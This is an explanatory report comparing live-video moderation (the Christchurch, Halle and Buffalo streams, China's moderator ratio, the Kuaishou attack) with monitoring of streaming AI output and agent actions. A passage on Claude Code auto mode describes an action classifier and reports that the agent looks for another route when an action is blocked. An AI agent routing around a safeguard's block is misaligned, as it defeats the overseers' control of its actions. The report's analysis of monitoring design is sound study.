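# The cost of moderating live video, and what it shows about monitoring AI output

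## How live video and AI output are checked while they run

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a service's rules or the law and acting on it, for example by removing the material, banning the account behind it or calling the police. Live video platforms do this work during the broadcast. Companies that run AI models have taken on a similar job. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, often while the user reads it, and an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task) takes a series of actions on somebody's computer. A check on either has to work with unfinished output.

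### Why a live stream is harder to check than an upload

When somebody uploads a video, the platform can scan the whole file before anyone else watches it. With a live stream, the platform has only the part that viewers have already seen or are about to see, and the part that would show whether the stream breaks the rules may not have happened yet. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at TikTok, reports that live streams also run much longer than short videos and need continuous monitoring. The computing would cost too much if the platform used the largest and most accurate models on all of them.

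Harm can continue while a live stream is being checked. On 4 August 2026, a celebrity blogger appeared to cut himself repeatedly during a TikTok broadcast. TikTok's automated system flagged the stream within minutes of its start and sent it to the US moderation team, according to a company spokesperson cited by Ray (2026) in *TikTok Explains Delay in Removing Perez Hilton’s Self-Harm Livestream*. The stream continued for 15 minutes, as Wells (2026) reported in *TikTok blames 'error' that allowed Perez Hilton livestream to continue*, and TikTok blamed "moderator error". The quick automated check helped little in this case because the next step, human moderation, failed.

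A live stream often leaves nothing to take down once it ends. Twitch, a live-streaming service, wrote in a transparency report that most of its enforcement doesn't involve removing content, because the offending content "is already gone" (quoted in GameDaily's *Twitch releases transparency report outlining policy enforcement*). Twitch therefore mainly penalizes the streamer, with a warning or a temporary ban.

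### The means of checking

Machine checks usually start from a sample. TikTok's system cuts each stream into 20-second clips and extracts some key frames, the sound and an automatic transcript of the speech. Later stages cannot recover anything the sample leaves out. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), a paper on moderation at a large video and live-streaming platform, points out that frames plus a transcript lose tone of voice, vocal intensity and every sound that isn't speech, such as a scream. Transcription also adds mistakes, so the moderation software may judge words that nobody spoke. The Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group, warns in *The Unique Challenges of Audio Content Moderation Part Two* that these mistakes are a particular problem with varieties of English that the product's makers did not plan for.

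The sample goes to a classifier, a model that scores content for how likely it is to break a given rule. A high enough score produces a flag, a signal that the item needs action or a closer look. Classifiers learn from examples, often many thousands, so they are worse at detecting rare events. Facebook's systems missed the video of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings partly for that reason, as company vice-president Guy Rosen explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*.

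Hash-matching software reduces a file to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of material that people have already identified as illegal. This is a good way to stop repeat uploads of the same file, but it does much less for live video. Twitch (2024) told a group of US senators that the vast majority of its content is new, and that rebroadcasting an old recording alters the pixels enough to defeat existing hash-matching tools.

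Viewers can also report what they see. Their reports cost the platform nothing to produce and come from people who know the context, but they depend on a viewer objecting. Facebook prioritizes reports about broadcasts that are still running, because emergency services may still be able to help. In June 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, proposed that every service with live streaming should be able to identify reports of imminent physical harm and have human moderators available at all times to act on them.

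Reports and flags go to human reviewers, who are the slowest part of the system. Twitch said that in the second half of 2023 it reviewed 95% of user reports and machine flags in under an hour. That is quick for a backlog of complaints, but a twenty-minute stream can end before anyone reviews the report.

### What corresponds to this when a model writes or acts

A language model produces text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and chat services commonly display them as they arrive. The user's prompt is complete before the model begins, so a check can read all of it, as with an uploaded video. The answer is more like live video, because a check that runs while the model is writing can read only what has been produced so far. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a classifier trained to forecast from an unfinished answer how harmful the likely continuations would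 be.

Sampling matters less for AI text than for video, because text is compact and a classifier can read all of it. The operator instead chooses how often to run the check. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Judgment to Interference* that a check that waits for the complete answer either lets harmful text reach the user before the service withdraws it or keeps the user waiting. They add that running an ordinary classifier repeatedly on the growing text avoids the wait, but it repeats work at every step, and a classifier trained on complete answers judges fragments badly.

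For AI output, the closest equivalent to hash matching is keyword matching, which looks for words or phrases already associated with a particular offence. A model writes new text each time, so keyword matching can miss a paraphrase. User reports are probably also less effective for AI chats, because a live stream has bystanders who can report it, while a chat usually has only one reader. A user who has just persuaded a model to give dangerous instructions has no reason to report it.

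With agents, the natural unit to check is the action. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a programming agent called Claude Code that at first asked its user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that the reviewer becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

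The replacement is a classifier that checks each action for destructive steps, such as mass deletion of files, before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Safe actions go ahead. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that the agent looks for another route when an action is blocked, and that the system goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In the company's testing, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that most subscription plans would have it on by default.

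### The basic terms

The same few terms describe all of these systems. The definitions of precision and recall below match those in Ofcom's *Annex 1-3 legal framework, impact assessment and glossary*.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score above which a classifier's result leads to action | With a threshold of 0.90, a stream scoring 0.93 goes to a moderator and one scoring 0.85 does not |
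| Precision | The share of flagged items that really break the rule | A classifier flags 100 clips and 80 of them break the rule: 80% |
| Recall | The share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags | 120 clips break the rule and the classifier flags 80 of them: 67% |
| Base rate | How common rule-breaking items are in all the material checked | 120 rule-breaking clips among 1.2 million: 0.01% |
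| Blocking check | A check that must finish before anyone sees the content or the agent acts | A programming agent waits for clearance before it deletes a folder |
| After-the-fact check | A check that runs once the content is out or the action is over | A moderator reviews a report after the stream has ended and bans the streamer |
| Detection delay | The time from the start of the harm to the moment somebody or something acts on it | An assault begins on camera at 9:00 and a moderator cuts the stream at 9:12: 12 minutes |

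The precision and recall figures in the table are close to real ones. Yew and colleagues report 67% recall at 80% precision for a TikTok classifier, though its main targets are sports events, television shows and films on unofficial channels, which are much easier to define than violence. A higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall, which fell to 47% when the engineers set the threshold for 90% precision. TikTok therefore uses more than one threshold. The system acts by itself only at the 90% level, and human moderators review less certain detections before anything happens to the streamer.

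The choice between a blocking check and an after-the-fact check is mostly about who bears the delay. A blocking check delays everyone, including the harmless majority. Rosen rejected a television-style broadcast delay for Facebook Live because it would not help with millions of broadcasts a day, and because it would slow down the user reports that the company relied on. The second reason is strong when people do the detecting, but weaker when a machine does. *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (2025) presents a prototype that checks for strobing light, a danger to photosensitive viewers, and may delay the video by only one group of pictures, a short stretch of frames that a player can decode independently.

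Strobing is easy to detect, however, and harder judgements need more context. TikTok's classifier takes about 0.4 seconds per clip on average, but it can't start until the full 20-second clip is available. Using it as a blocking check would delay every broadcast by about 20 seconds.

The case for blocking is stronger for agents because a single command can wipe a database, and a late check can't prevent any of that harm. The harm from a stream usually grows with each minute, so a late check still prevents some of it.

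### What goes into the bill

The cost of checking has five parts, and only the first three appear in the operator's accounts as spending on moderation.

- Machine checks on everything. The operator pays for these on each stream, answer or action, harmless or not, so they grow with total output.
- Closer checks on flagged items. A bigger model may take a second look at whatever the first one flags. Engineers call such a chain a cascade, and its cost depends heavily on the escalation rate, the share of items that one stage passes to the next.
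- Human review. This buys speed as well as judgement: Twitch (2021) quadrupled the number of people available to review user reports in a year and cut the median response time by 96%. It also has a human cost, since the work can damage moderators' mental health.
- Wrongly stopped users. A false alarm, meaning a flag on harmless content, can end somebody's broadcast, withhold a useful answer or halt an agent halfway through a job. Appeals then send the case back to human reviewers, who cost money again.
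- Harm missed. Victims and viewers bear most of this, which makes it the hardest part to put a figure on.

Reducing one part of the cost of moderation tends to raise another. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* covers hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. It says that a provider that tunes its matching towards recall should expect more false positives and will probably need people to review a greater share of the matches.

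### A worked example: one attack in ten million streams

The base rate, here the share of streams that show an attack, affects the cost of moderation more than newcomers expect. Suppose a hypothetical service carries 10 million live streams a day, and one of them shows an attack. Its classifier never misses an attack and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless streams, but that still produces about 10,000 false alarms. If a moderator needs two minutes to review each one, finding the single attack takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts.

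The general relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With a recall of 1, a base rate of one in 10 million and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, precision is about 0.01%. On a test set in which half the streams showed attacks, the same classifier's precision would be 99.9%, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse guide. This classifier is 99.9% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99999% accurate and would miss every attack.

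A large company can afford 42 shifts a day; Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers in 2019. But the example assumes each stream is checked once, and a live system checks it repeatedly. An hour of video contains 180 clips of 20 seconds. If every stream lasted an hour and the 0.1% applied to each clip, there would be 1.8 million false alarms a day, requiring 60,000 hours of review, or 7,500 shifts. The workload would be lower in practice, because false alarms cluster in the same streams and a moderator can dismiss several at once. Still, each additional check is another chance for error, and the same applies to a classifier that scores every token of a long AI answer.

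Moderators may also struggle to stay attentive when so few flags are real attacks. Even in the milder version, a moderator who handles 240 flags in a shift would see a real attack about once in 42 shifts. Rosen also worried that if Facebook's system flagged thousands of live-streamed video games as violence, reviewers could miss the real-world videos among them.

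## Shootings broadcast live on Facebook and Twitch

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of video on Facebook Live from a head-mounted camera. On Yom Kippur, 9 October 2019, a gunman in Halle, Germany, streamed on Twitch as he failed to get into a synagogue and then killed two people. On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He also streamed on Twitch, and he had modelled his attack on Christchurch, including the use of a helmet camera.

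The figures below come from Rosen's account for Facebook, Twitch's posts about Halle as reproduced in Bounding Into Comics' *Twitch Responds to Shooting Near German Synagogue That Was Livestreamed* (2019), and *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review of the third attack by the British regulator Ofcom.

| | Christchurch | Halle | Buffalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of broadcast | 17 minutes | 35 minutes | Under 25 minutes, with the violence at the end |
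| Live audience | Fewer than 200 views | About 5 viewers | 28 viewers or fewer |
| Platform's action | Removed the video at least 29 minutes after the broadcast began | Removed the recording about 65 minutes after the broadcast began | Cut the stream less than 2 minutes after the first shots |
| Later views of the original on the same platform | About 3,800 | About 2,200 | No figure published |
| Copies | About 1.5 million uploads to Facebook, in over 800 variants | No figure published | About 130 distinct videos and 740 distinct images in an industry database |

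Neither company published its 2019 removal time, but both can be worked out from other figures. The Christchurch video was still up 29 minutes after it began, when a user reported it. In its first statement, quoted by Fortune (2019), Facebook said the police had alerted it "shortly after the livestream commenced". That is hard to reconcile with Rosen's later account, in which Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. In the Halle case, Twitch said that people watched an automatic recording for 30 minutes before somebody flagged it. If the recording appeared as soon as the stream ended, the stream and recording were up for a total of 65 minutes before the flag.

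News reports have often understated these delays. Hadero (2022), writing for the Associated Press, compared Twitch's two minutes in Buffalo with 17 minutes for Facebook, and Fortune (2019) wrote that the Halle broadcast lasted 35 minutes before it came down. The 17 and 35 minutes are the lengths of broadcasts that apparently nobody stopped. The Buffalo figure starts from the first shots, which is the right starting point for a detection delay but means the three times are not exactly comparable.

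### Why Facebook's software missed Christchurch

Facebook's classifier for graphic violence gave the Christchurch stream a fairly low score, according to an internal company document from June 2019. The whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed the document, and Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes it.

Rosen's public reasons, the shortage of examples and the resemblance to video games, together help explain that low score. The software had so few real shootings filmed by the gunman to learn from that it had little basis for telling such footage from a game. Facebook could have lowered the threshold until a stream like this one was flagged, but that risked flagging large numbers of games, as Rosen feared. Neil Potts, the company's public policy director, told British lawmakers that the camera angle made detection harder, according to Fortune's *Facebook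 Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019).

Twitch has the same problem, and it is probably worse there because so many of its streams show games. A former employee said in *How Twitch took down Buffalo shooter’s stream in under 2 minutes* (Grayson, 2022) that the company had plenty of pornography to train its software on but very little footage of real shootings. Game developers also work hard to make the violence in their games look real.

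Facebook partly fixed the shortage of examples by collecting police and body-camera footage, recreational shooting videos, simulations and military video, and training its software on them. Before that, its systems could detect violence only after five minutes of broadcast. The Christchurch stream continued for another 12 minutes past that point, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the systems missed it. After the retraining, according to the leaked document, Facebook could flag a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

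That is a large improvement if it held up outside the company's own tests, but later failures listed by Gizmodo give some reason for doubt. The shooting of David Dorn, a retired police chief, appeared on Facebook Live in 2020, and a few months later a man broadcast his girlfriend's shooting. Gizmodo gives no cause for either failure, but software trained on the gunman's view may do badly when somebody films from another angle. Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that helps people document human rights abuses and was advising Facebook, also told Good Morning America to expect a significant number of false alarms even with large training sets.

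### Viewers as detectors

Facebook's software did not flag the stream, so the company depended on its users, and nobody reported the stream while it was live. Explaining this in an April 2019 interview transcribed by the NZ Herald, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that most of the live views seemed to come from an online community outside Facebook that the gunman had told about his plan, and that many of those viewers were copying the video. People who come to copy the footage are unlikely to report it.

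The Halle shooting followed a similar pattern. Twitch said that the video had not appeared in its recommendations or directories, and that people seemed to be sharing it through messaging services. Viewers watched the recording about 2,200 times before anyone flagged it.

Whether anyone reports a live attack depends heavily on who is watching. If each viewer independently had a 1% chance of reporting an attack, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n viewers, or about 87% with 200 viewers, 25% with 28 and 5% with five. On these assumptions, Christchurch was the attack most likely to produce a live report, but it produced none. Invited sympathizers don't behave like a random sample of users, and planned attacks are the most likely to have an invited audience.

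Facebook did not prioritize the first user report of the Christchurch video, which arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. In 2018 it had extended its priority for reports about live broadcasts to those that had ended in the past few hours, but it had so far applied the extension only to reports of suicide. The user had correctly given another reason, so Facebook handled the report under different procedures, as it did a number of later ones.

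Faster handling might have reduced the audience for the recording, though it could not have shortened the broadcast. Fewer than 200 of the roughly 4,000 views on Facebook were live, so about 95% came afterwards. Rosen did not disclose how many of those came after the first report, and without that number nobody outside the company can work out how much difference the misrouting made. Facebook later let users report violence or terrorism with one click instead of several steps. Ofcom supports this kind of change, warning that users may give up or report later if they have to log in or send an email first.

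Twitch did far better in Buffalo, but it would not say exactly how, for fear of helping imitators. Angela Hession, its head of trust and safety, told Grayson that the company combined "proactive detection" with user reports and urgent escalation to human specialists. Twitch's public statement, reproduced in GamesIndustry.biz's *Twitch details response after Buffalo shooter livestreamed mass shooting*, thanked users for reports that help it remove harmful content "in real time", but did not say that it had received one in this case. CNN's *Twitch says livestream of Buffalo mass shooting was removed* (2022) reports that the company did not immediately answer follow-up questions.

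Megan Squire, a technology expert at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that another viewer had probably flagged the stream. This is the most plausible explanation, because Twitch's software had trouble detecting real violence and the gunman had sent the link to several people shortly before the attack, any of whom could have reported it.

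A member of staff probably made the decision, whatever raised the alarm. Rob Lewington, who ran safety operations, had said a week earlier that a human was involved in all of Twitch's decisions. He had also said that the company resolved 80% of user reports in under ten minutes, so two minutes was quick even by its own standards. Twitch is the only source for the two-minute figure. Ofcom accepted it after a detailed briefing, but chose not to open a formal investigation and made no formal findings of fact.

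### Why copies outlasted the streams

Twitch cut the Buffalo stream early, and at most 28 people watched it live, but millions later saw the video. Ofcom thinks a viewer probably recorded it, though this is unproven. Twitch told Ofcom that nobody had used Twitch's own tools to download or copy the footage.

The main defence against copies is hash matching, and by volume it worked well after Christchurch. Facebook found 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them, about four in five, at upload, before anyone could watch them on the site. It removed the other 300,000 after users had posted them.

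The rest got through mostly because people had changed the video. Some edited it to defeat the matching. Others changed it unintentionally by filming a television with a phone, recording their own screen or cutting the footage for a website. Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct variants and began matching the soundtrack to catch versions whose picture had changed too much to match visually. In May 2019, it put $7.5 million into university research on detecting manipulated media.

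The four-in-five figure leaves out any copies that Facebook never found. A year later, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified eight versions still on the site, all apparently there since shortly after the attack. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* noted that Facebook had not disclosed how long the posted copies stayed up on average or the full extent of user engagement with them, so the size of the audience for the 300,000 copies is unknown.

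By 2022 the large platforms were pooling their fingerprints through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. In an emergency, members add fingerprints of the attacker's material to a shared database. Each member then searches its own service and applies its own rules to what it finds. Ofcom notes that pooling also spreads mistakes, because many sites can remove a harmless video if it is added to the database by mistake.

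GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) says the emergency procedure for Buffalo started at 4:52 pm. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) says the shooting started at 2:30 pm, so the shared response began 2 hours and 22 minutes later. Over the next day or so, members added about 130 visually distinct videos. That is far fewer than the 800 variants of the Christchurch video, but different organisations counted them, so the difference is only weak evidence that fewer versions of the Buffalo video existed.

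The database also could not match posts that only linked to the video, because it held fingerprints of the video itself. People put copies on small file-hosting sites outside GIFCT and posted the links on the big platforms. One link to a copy on the hosting site Streamable gathered 46,000 shares on Facebook and stayed there for more than ten hours, according to Grayson. GIFCT had announced in 2021 a system for sharing fingerprints of links, but it was not yet running. New York State's investigators, quoted in Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions*, found that one platform could not identify posts with such links even after users had reported them.

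Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed group, tries to fill this gap by alerting platforms of any size. By 19 May it had found 105 copies of the video and the gunman's manifesto across 26 platforms. By 27 May it had counted 133 links and sent 62 alerts to seven companies (Tech Against Terrorism, 2022).

Demand for the footage may matter more than any of these countermeasures. In September 2022 a gunman in Memphis, Tennessee, broadcast part of his attack on Facebook Live. GIFCT used the same emergency procedure as in Buffalo, but GIFCT (2022) recorded only about 50 distinct items, nearly all of them videos. Ofcom attributes the difference to ideology, because a small, dedicated following promoted the Buffalo video, while the Memphis attack did not appear to have an ideological motive. The regulator concluded that the industry's response seemed to have very little effect on how far each video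 spread. Two cases can't establish that in general, but they do cast doubt on the idea that removing a video quickly is enough to stop it spreading.

Such incidents have probably become more common. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 12 activations between March 2019 and August 2025 for material made by an attacker, and 10 between January and mid-November 2026. GIFCT changed its categories in September 2025, and the material is not always a live stream, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

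### The argument over a broadcast delay

If one recording is enough for footage to spread, the obvious remedy is to block the footage before anyone sees it. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, proposed this in an October 2022 report on the Buffalo attack. The report called Twitch's response time "still too much". Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* quotes her argument that even so short a video could spread widely and inspire future attacks.

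James wanted Congress to require platforms to delay livestreams, as live television does, if they were to keep the protection of Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Robertson (2022), in *New York attorney general calls for laws banning murderers’ livestreams of killings*, explains that the delay would apply only to users the platform had not verified or who lacked other marks of trust, such as a clean streaming history or a reasonable number of followers. Platforms would also have to limit how much their algorithms promoted those users' streams.

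Facebook had rejected a general delay three years earlier, citing the number of broadcasts. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because holding a video back for a minute takes no moderator. The number of broadcasts would be decisive only if people had to watch every stream during that minute, for which Facebook "would have to hire millions of people", as the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan told the University of Virginia. If software watches the streams, the burden on people depends on how many false alarms it raises. False alarms are a real problem when attacks are so rare, but they are a separate problem from the number of broadcasts.

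Its other point, that a delay would slow down user reports, is much stronger. Suppose a gunman fires the first shot at noon and moderators, alerted by a viewer, cut the stream 90 seconds after the shot appears on screen. Without a delay, the stream ends at 12:01:30. With a two-minute delay, viewers see the shot at 12:02 and the stream ends at 12:03:30. Viewers see the same 90 seconds of violence either way, but the police hear about it two minutes later. A delay keeps footage from viewers only if something checks the stream before they get it and that check leads to action before the delay runs out. The same is true of holding back an AI model's text.

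A delay of a few minutes would have achieved nothing in Christchurch, because Facebook's software raised no flag during the broadcast. Zuckerberg overstated the case when he said that a delay "might" have helped. If software actually flagged a shooting within 12 seconds, a 30-second delay could keep the entire attack off the air, provided that the company let the software cut streams on its own. If a moderator has to confirm each flag, the delay must cover that step too. Twitch's whole response took nearly two minutes in the Buffalo shooting, and up to ten minutes for most reports.

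James's report recommends restrictions "tailored to identify first-person violence before it can be widely disseminated". In 2019 Just Security doubted that automated review could catch violence within seconds or even minutes. Facebook's 12-second detection time partly answers that doubt, but the shootings its systems missed in 2020 suggest the doubt was still reasonable.

Facebook also argued that slower reports would mean slower help from the police. These cases do little to support this argument. Nobody reported the Christchurch stream while it was live, and the police alerted Facebook to the attack, whereas the argument depends on Facebook alerting the police. The argument is stronger for suicides, where a quick report may bring help to somebody who is still alive.

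A delay would also disrupt harmless broadcasts. Zuckerberg said it would "fundamentally break what live streaming is for people", because viewers comment and the broadcaster answers, as at a birthday party. John Edwards, New Zealand's privacy commissioner, called Zuckerberg's comments "pretty disingenuous" and suggested that a delay might be a good thing, according to ITPro's *New Zealand privacy commissioner brands Facebook as "morally bankrupt"*.

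James's narrower version spares established streamers, but it doesn't really answer Zuckerberg. Someone who broadcasts a birthday party to a few friends probably has no streaming history and few followers. The Halle gunman fits the same description, since his account was two months old and had been used for one earlier attempt to stream. A rule based on track record would have delayed his broadcast along with many harmless ones.

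Just Security also objected that authoritarian governments could demand that platforms use the delay to cut off dissidents. And an attacker can always film without broadcasting and have the video uploaded later. But New York's investigators found that believing others were watching in real time had galvanized the Buffalo gunman, so a delay that reliably kept attacks off the air might still remove some of the motive. Without a good detector, the delay would burden every new streamer and remove none of that motive.

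### Who may go live

James could only recommend these changes. The platforms had meanwhile adopted a simpler measure, which was to limit who may broadcast.

Facebook acted first, two months after the Christchurch shooting. Rosen (2019), in *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research*, announced a "one strike" policy. Anyone who broke the company's most serious rules once, anywhere on Facebook, would lose access to Live for a set period, such as 30 days. Sharing a terrorist group's statement without context would be enough. Previously, Facebook had usually just removed the post, and blocked the account for a time if the user kept breaking the rules.

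Other services restricted who could broadcast or watch live streams. Ofcom found that, as of October 2022, YouTube required at least 50 subscribers to stream from a phone, or 1,000 if the user was under 18. TikTok required streamers to meet a minimum age and follower count. Facebook let only account holders watch live streams. Twitch required an account to broadcast but not to watch.

These limits need no classifier and don't delay anyone who qualifies. But they rely on what a platform already knows about a user, so the one-strike policy does nothing about a first-time offender or someone whose earlier offences Facebook missed. A minimum number of subscribers would probably have kept the Halle gunman from streaming on his nearly unused account, but it would also have shut out every other beginner.

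A 50-subscriber minimum for streaming is less likely to stop a patient planner. The Buffalo gunman began preparing in earnest about four months before the attack, so he would have had time to collect the subscribers. He kept a diary that covered bandwidth problems and how to connect his camera to a phone. According to the diary, he first thought of using Facebook, as the Christchurch gunman had, and then chose Twitch, noting, among other differences, that people could watch there without an account.

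## China's rule of one moderator for every fifty live channels

China's broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, requires platforms to have at least one frontline moderator for every 50 live channels, under a notice dated 12 November 2020.

The regulator published the notice on 23 November (Zhao, 2020, *Notice issued for real-name management of livestreams, online shows*). The rules took effect immediately, according to Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Underage Splurging on Livestreamers* (2020). Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video and live-streaming company, summarized them in the *Regulatory Overview* of its January 2021 share prospectus.

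According to that summary, the notice covers broadcasts that sell goods and online shows, where viewers send performers virtual gifts that cost real money. Platforms must train their moderators and register those who pass. Every quarter, platforms must report their numbers of channels, streamers and moderators to the provincial branch of the regulator. Show platforms must also label each channel by category, and streamers need permission to change the label. The labels should help moderators a little, because they make it easier to notice when a cooking channel shows something else.

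The ratio probably still applies, though this is an inference rather than an official confirmation. *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), a newer set of rules for live-stream selling, came into force on 1 February 2026. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Cyberspace Administration of China issued it under laws on e-commerce, consumer protection and cybersecurity, so it would not normally cancel a notice from a different agency, the broadcasting regulator.

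### What one moderator in fifty can see

A moderator who divides attention evenly among 50 channels can watch each one for 1.2 seconds a minute, or 72 seconds an hour. Looking at every channel once a minute requires 24,000 glances in an eight-hour shift.

A moderator who checked all fifty channels once a minute would have 1.2 seconds for each. In theory, they would see any violation lasting a minute or more within a minute of its start, whereas the Christchurch video was up for at least 29 minutes. But five seconds of nudity would have only about a one-in-ten chance of coinciding with a glance, and 1.2 seconds is too short to hear a sentence or to tell a real shooting from a game. If the moderator watched each channel for 12 seconds at a time, they would get back to it only every ten minutes.

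The ratio looks more generous if software flags clips for the moderator to review. Fifty channels produce 9,000 clips of 20 seconds an hour. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them and each flag takes two minutes to review, as in the worked example earlier, false alarms occupy the moderator for 18 minutes an hour. The false-alarm rate could rise to about 0.33% before they filled the hour. Whether one moderator is enough for fifty channels therefore depends mostly on the software, which the ratio does not regulate.

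The number of moderators the rule requires grows in proportion to the number of channels. The table assumes that channels broadcast around the clock and moderators work eight-hour shifts, five days a week.

| Channels on air at once | Moderators on duty | Moderators over three shifts | Employees needed to cover days off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 800 | 2,400 | 3,360 |
| 80,000 | 1,600 | 4,800 | 6,720 |
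| 160,000 | 3,200 | 9,600 | 13,440 |

The rule allows no economy of scale, because the number of moderators must grow in proportion to the number of live channels. Software costs also rise with volume, since each graphics processor can handle only so many streams, but a company can add processors much faster than it can train and register people. Hiring people to read everything an AI model writes would likewise require staff to grow in proportion to the model's output.

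The wording also allows a much weaker reading. The *Regulatory Overview* describes an "overall ratio" of moderators to channels, which could count every moderator the platform employs, including those off duty. The platform with 40,000 channels would then need only 800 moderators. About 190 would be on duty at any time, each responsible for 210 channels, and each channel would get 0.29 seconds of attention a minute. Chen's news report, *China blocks teens, unverified users from spending on livestreaming apps*, repeats the ratio but doesn't make clear which reading is right.

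### What platforms disclose and what the rule achieves

The quarterly figures go to provincial officials, so outsiders have little data, but Kuaishou's numbers from 2020 give some idea of the scale. The company said its software analysed more than a million hours of live streams a day, or an average of about 42,000 channels on air at once. Covering them under the stricter reading would take about 3,500 employees.

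Kuaishou had 10,552 full-time employees in customer service and operations at the end of September 2020. Its staff breakdown does not show how many moderated live streams, but the total suggests that the company could have met even the stricter reading of the rule. Software screened the channels, and moderators also checked them continuously and took screenshots or recordings of suspected violations. The company has since added large language models to its machine and human review, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Halts Livestreams After Moderation Failure Floods Platform With Explicit Content* (2025).

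The rule looks affordable nationally as well. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu said, alongside industry data for 2023, that the main short-video platforms host more than 3.5 million live sessions a day. If the average session lasted an hour, the stricter reading would require about 12,000 employees across these platforms, fewer than Facebook's 15,000 or so reviewers in 2019. If it lasted three hours, the rule would require nearly 37,000. These figures assume an average load, and evening peaks would need more people on duty.

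The rule sets a minimum level of staffing. A platform cannot keep adding live channels without adding moderators, and officials can check the ratio without judging any streams. But the rule sets no limit on detection delay and no target for recall, so a platform could comply even if its moderators were tired and watching the wrong channels.

Group live streaming, in which several performers appear together and compete for gifts, shows the limits of a staffing ratio. About 8,000 such channels go live in China each day, according to Sixth Tone. Even if all of them were live at once, 160 moderators would satisfy the ratio. Yet China's internet regulator had penalized more than 1,840 group-streaming accounts by August 2026 (Global Times, *China’s cyberspace regulator penalizes over 1,840 accounts for misconduct in group livestreaming*, 2026). Some had used coded phrases such as "unlock benefits"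 to get viewers to send gifts or money. A moderator who checks a channel for a second or two will rarely catch such phrases. The number of penalties does not show how many other violations the platforms' moderators stopped.

### The flood of obscene streams on Kuaishou

At about 10 pm on 22 December 2025, pornographic and violent videos began to appear on live channels across Kuaishou, which had more than 400 million daily users. In its *Voluntary Announcement* (2025) to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day, Kuaishou blamed an attack by "cyberthreat actors" and said it had informed the police. The announcement confirms the starting time but does not give the number of accounts, the duration or the cost.

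The usual figure of about 17,000 accounts comes from Qi-Anxin, a Chinese cybersecurity firm that tracked the attack, and is cited in *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses* (Li, 2025). It is the only specific count in the major reports. Estimates of the number of broadcasts vary more. Li wrote of "tens of thousands" of illicit streams, while NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported thousands of videos. Both could be right if the reporters were counting different things, but neither explained how the count was made.

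Qi-Anxin estimated that the attack lasted 90 minutes. NBC Palm Springs attributed the same figure to Kuaishou, though it is not in the stock exchange announcement. Yicai's *Kuaishou’s Shares Slide After Hackers Flood Livestreams With Explicit Content* gave "over an hour". A duration of 60 to 90 minutes is therefore reasonably well supported, and 17,000 accounts is a plausible estimate from one firm.

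At first Kuaishou banned accounts one by one. Users cited in Asia News Network's *‘Has Kuaishou gone mad?’* said that some bans came quickly but that new accounts kept streaming obscene material. Some of the channels reportedly drew tens of thousands of viewers. Kuaishou eventually shut down all live streaming, and by midnight the section appeared to have no broadcasts, legitimate or obscene. Service began to return at about 2 am.

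Kuaishou knew about the problem while it was happening but could not remove the streams fast enough. Unlike in the Christchurch case, detection was not the problem, because the material was blatant and the audience was huge.

How the accounts got on air is still unclear. Chinese rules in force since 2016 require platforms to check the identity documents of anyone who broadcasts. According to Li, industry analysis pointed to a mass of newly registered accounts, and Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, thought the attackers had used automated services to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. That would not have given them 17,000 sets of identity documents. Other experts mentioned stolen accounts and leaks by insiders, either of which would better explain how the accounts got past the identity checks.

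It is also unclear how much AI was involved, despite the headlines. Kuaishou said the attackers used prerecorded videos, and Fong said the streams were probably AI-generated faces or looped recordings. Scripts that register accounts and play files would have been enough to carry out the attack. Peng Gen, head of a Beijing security company, considered the technology unsophisticated and criticized Kuaishou's slow emergency response, according to Caixin.

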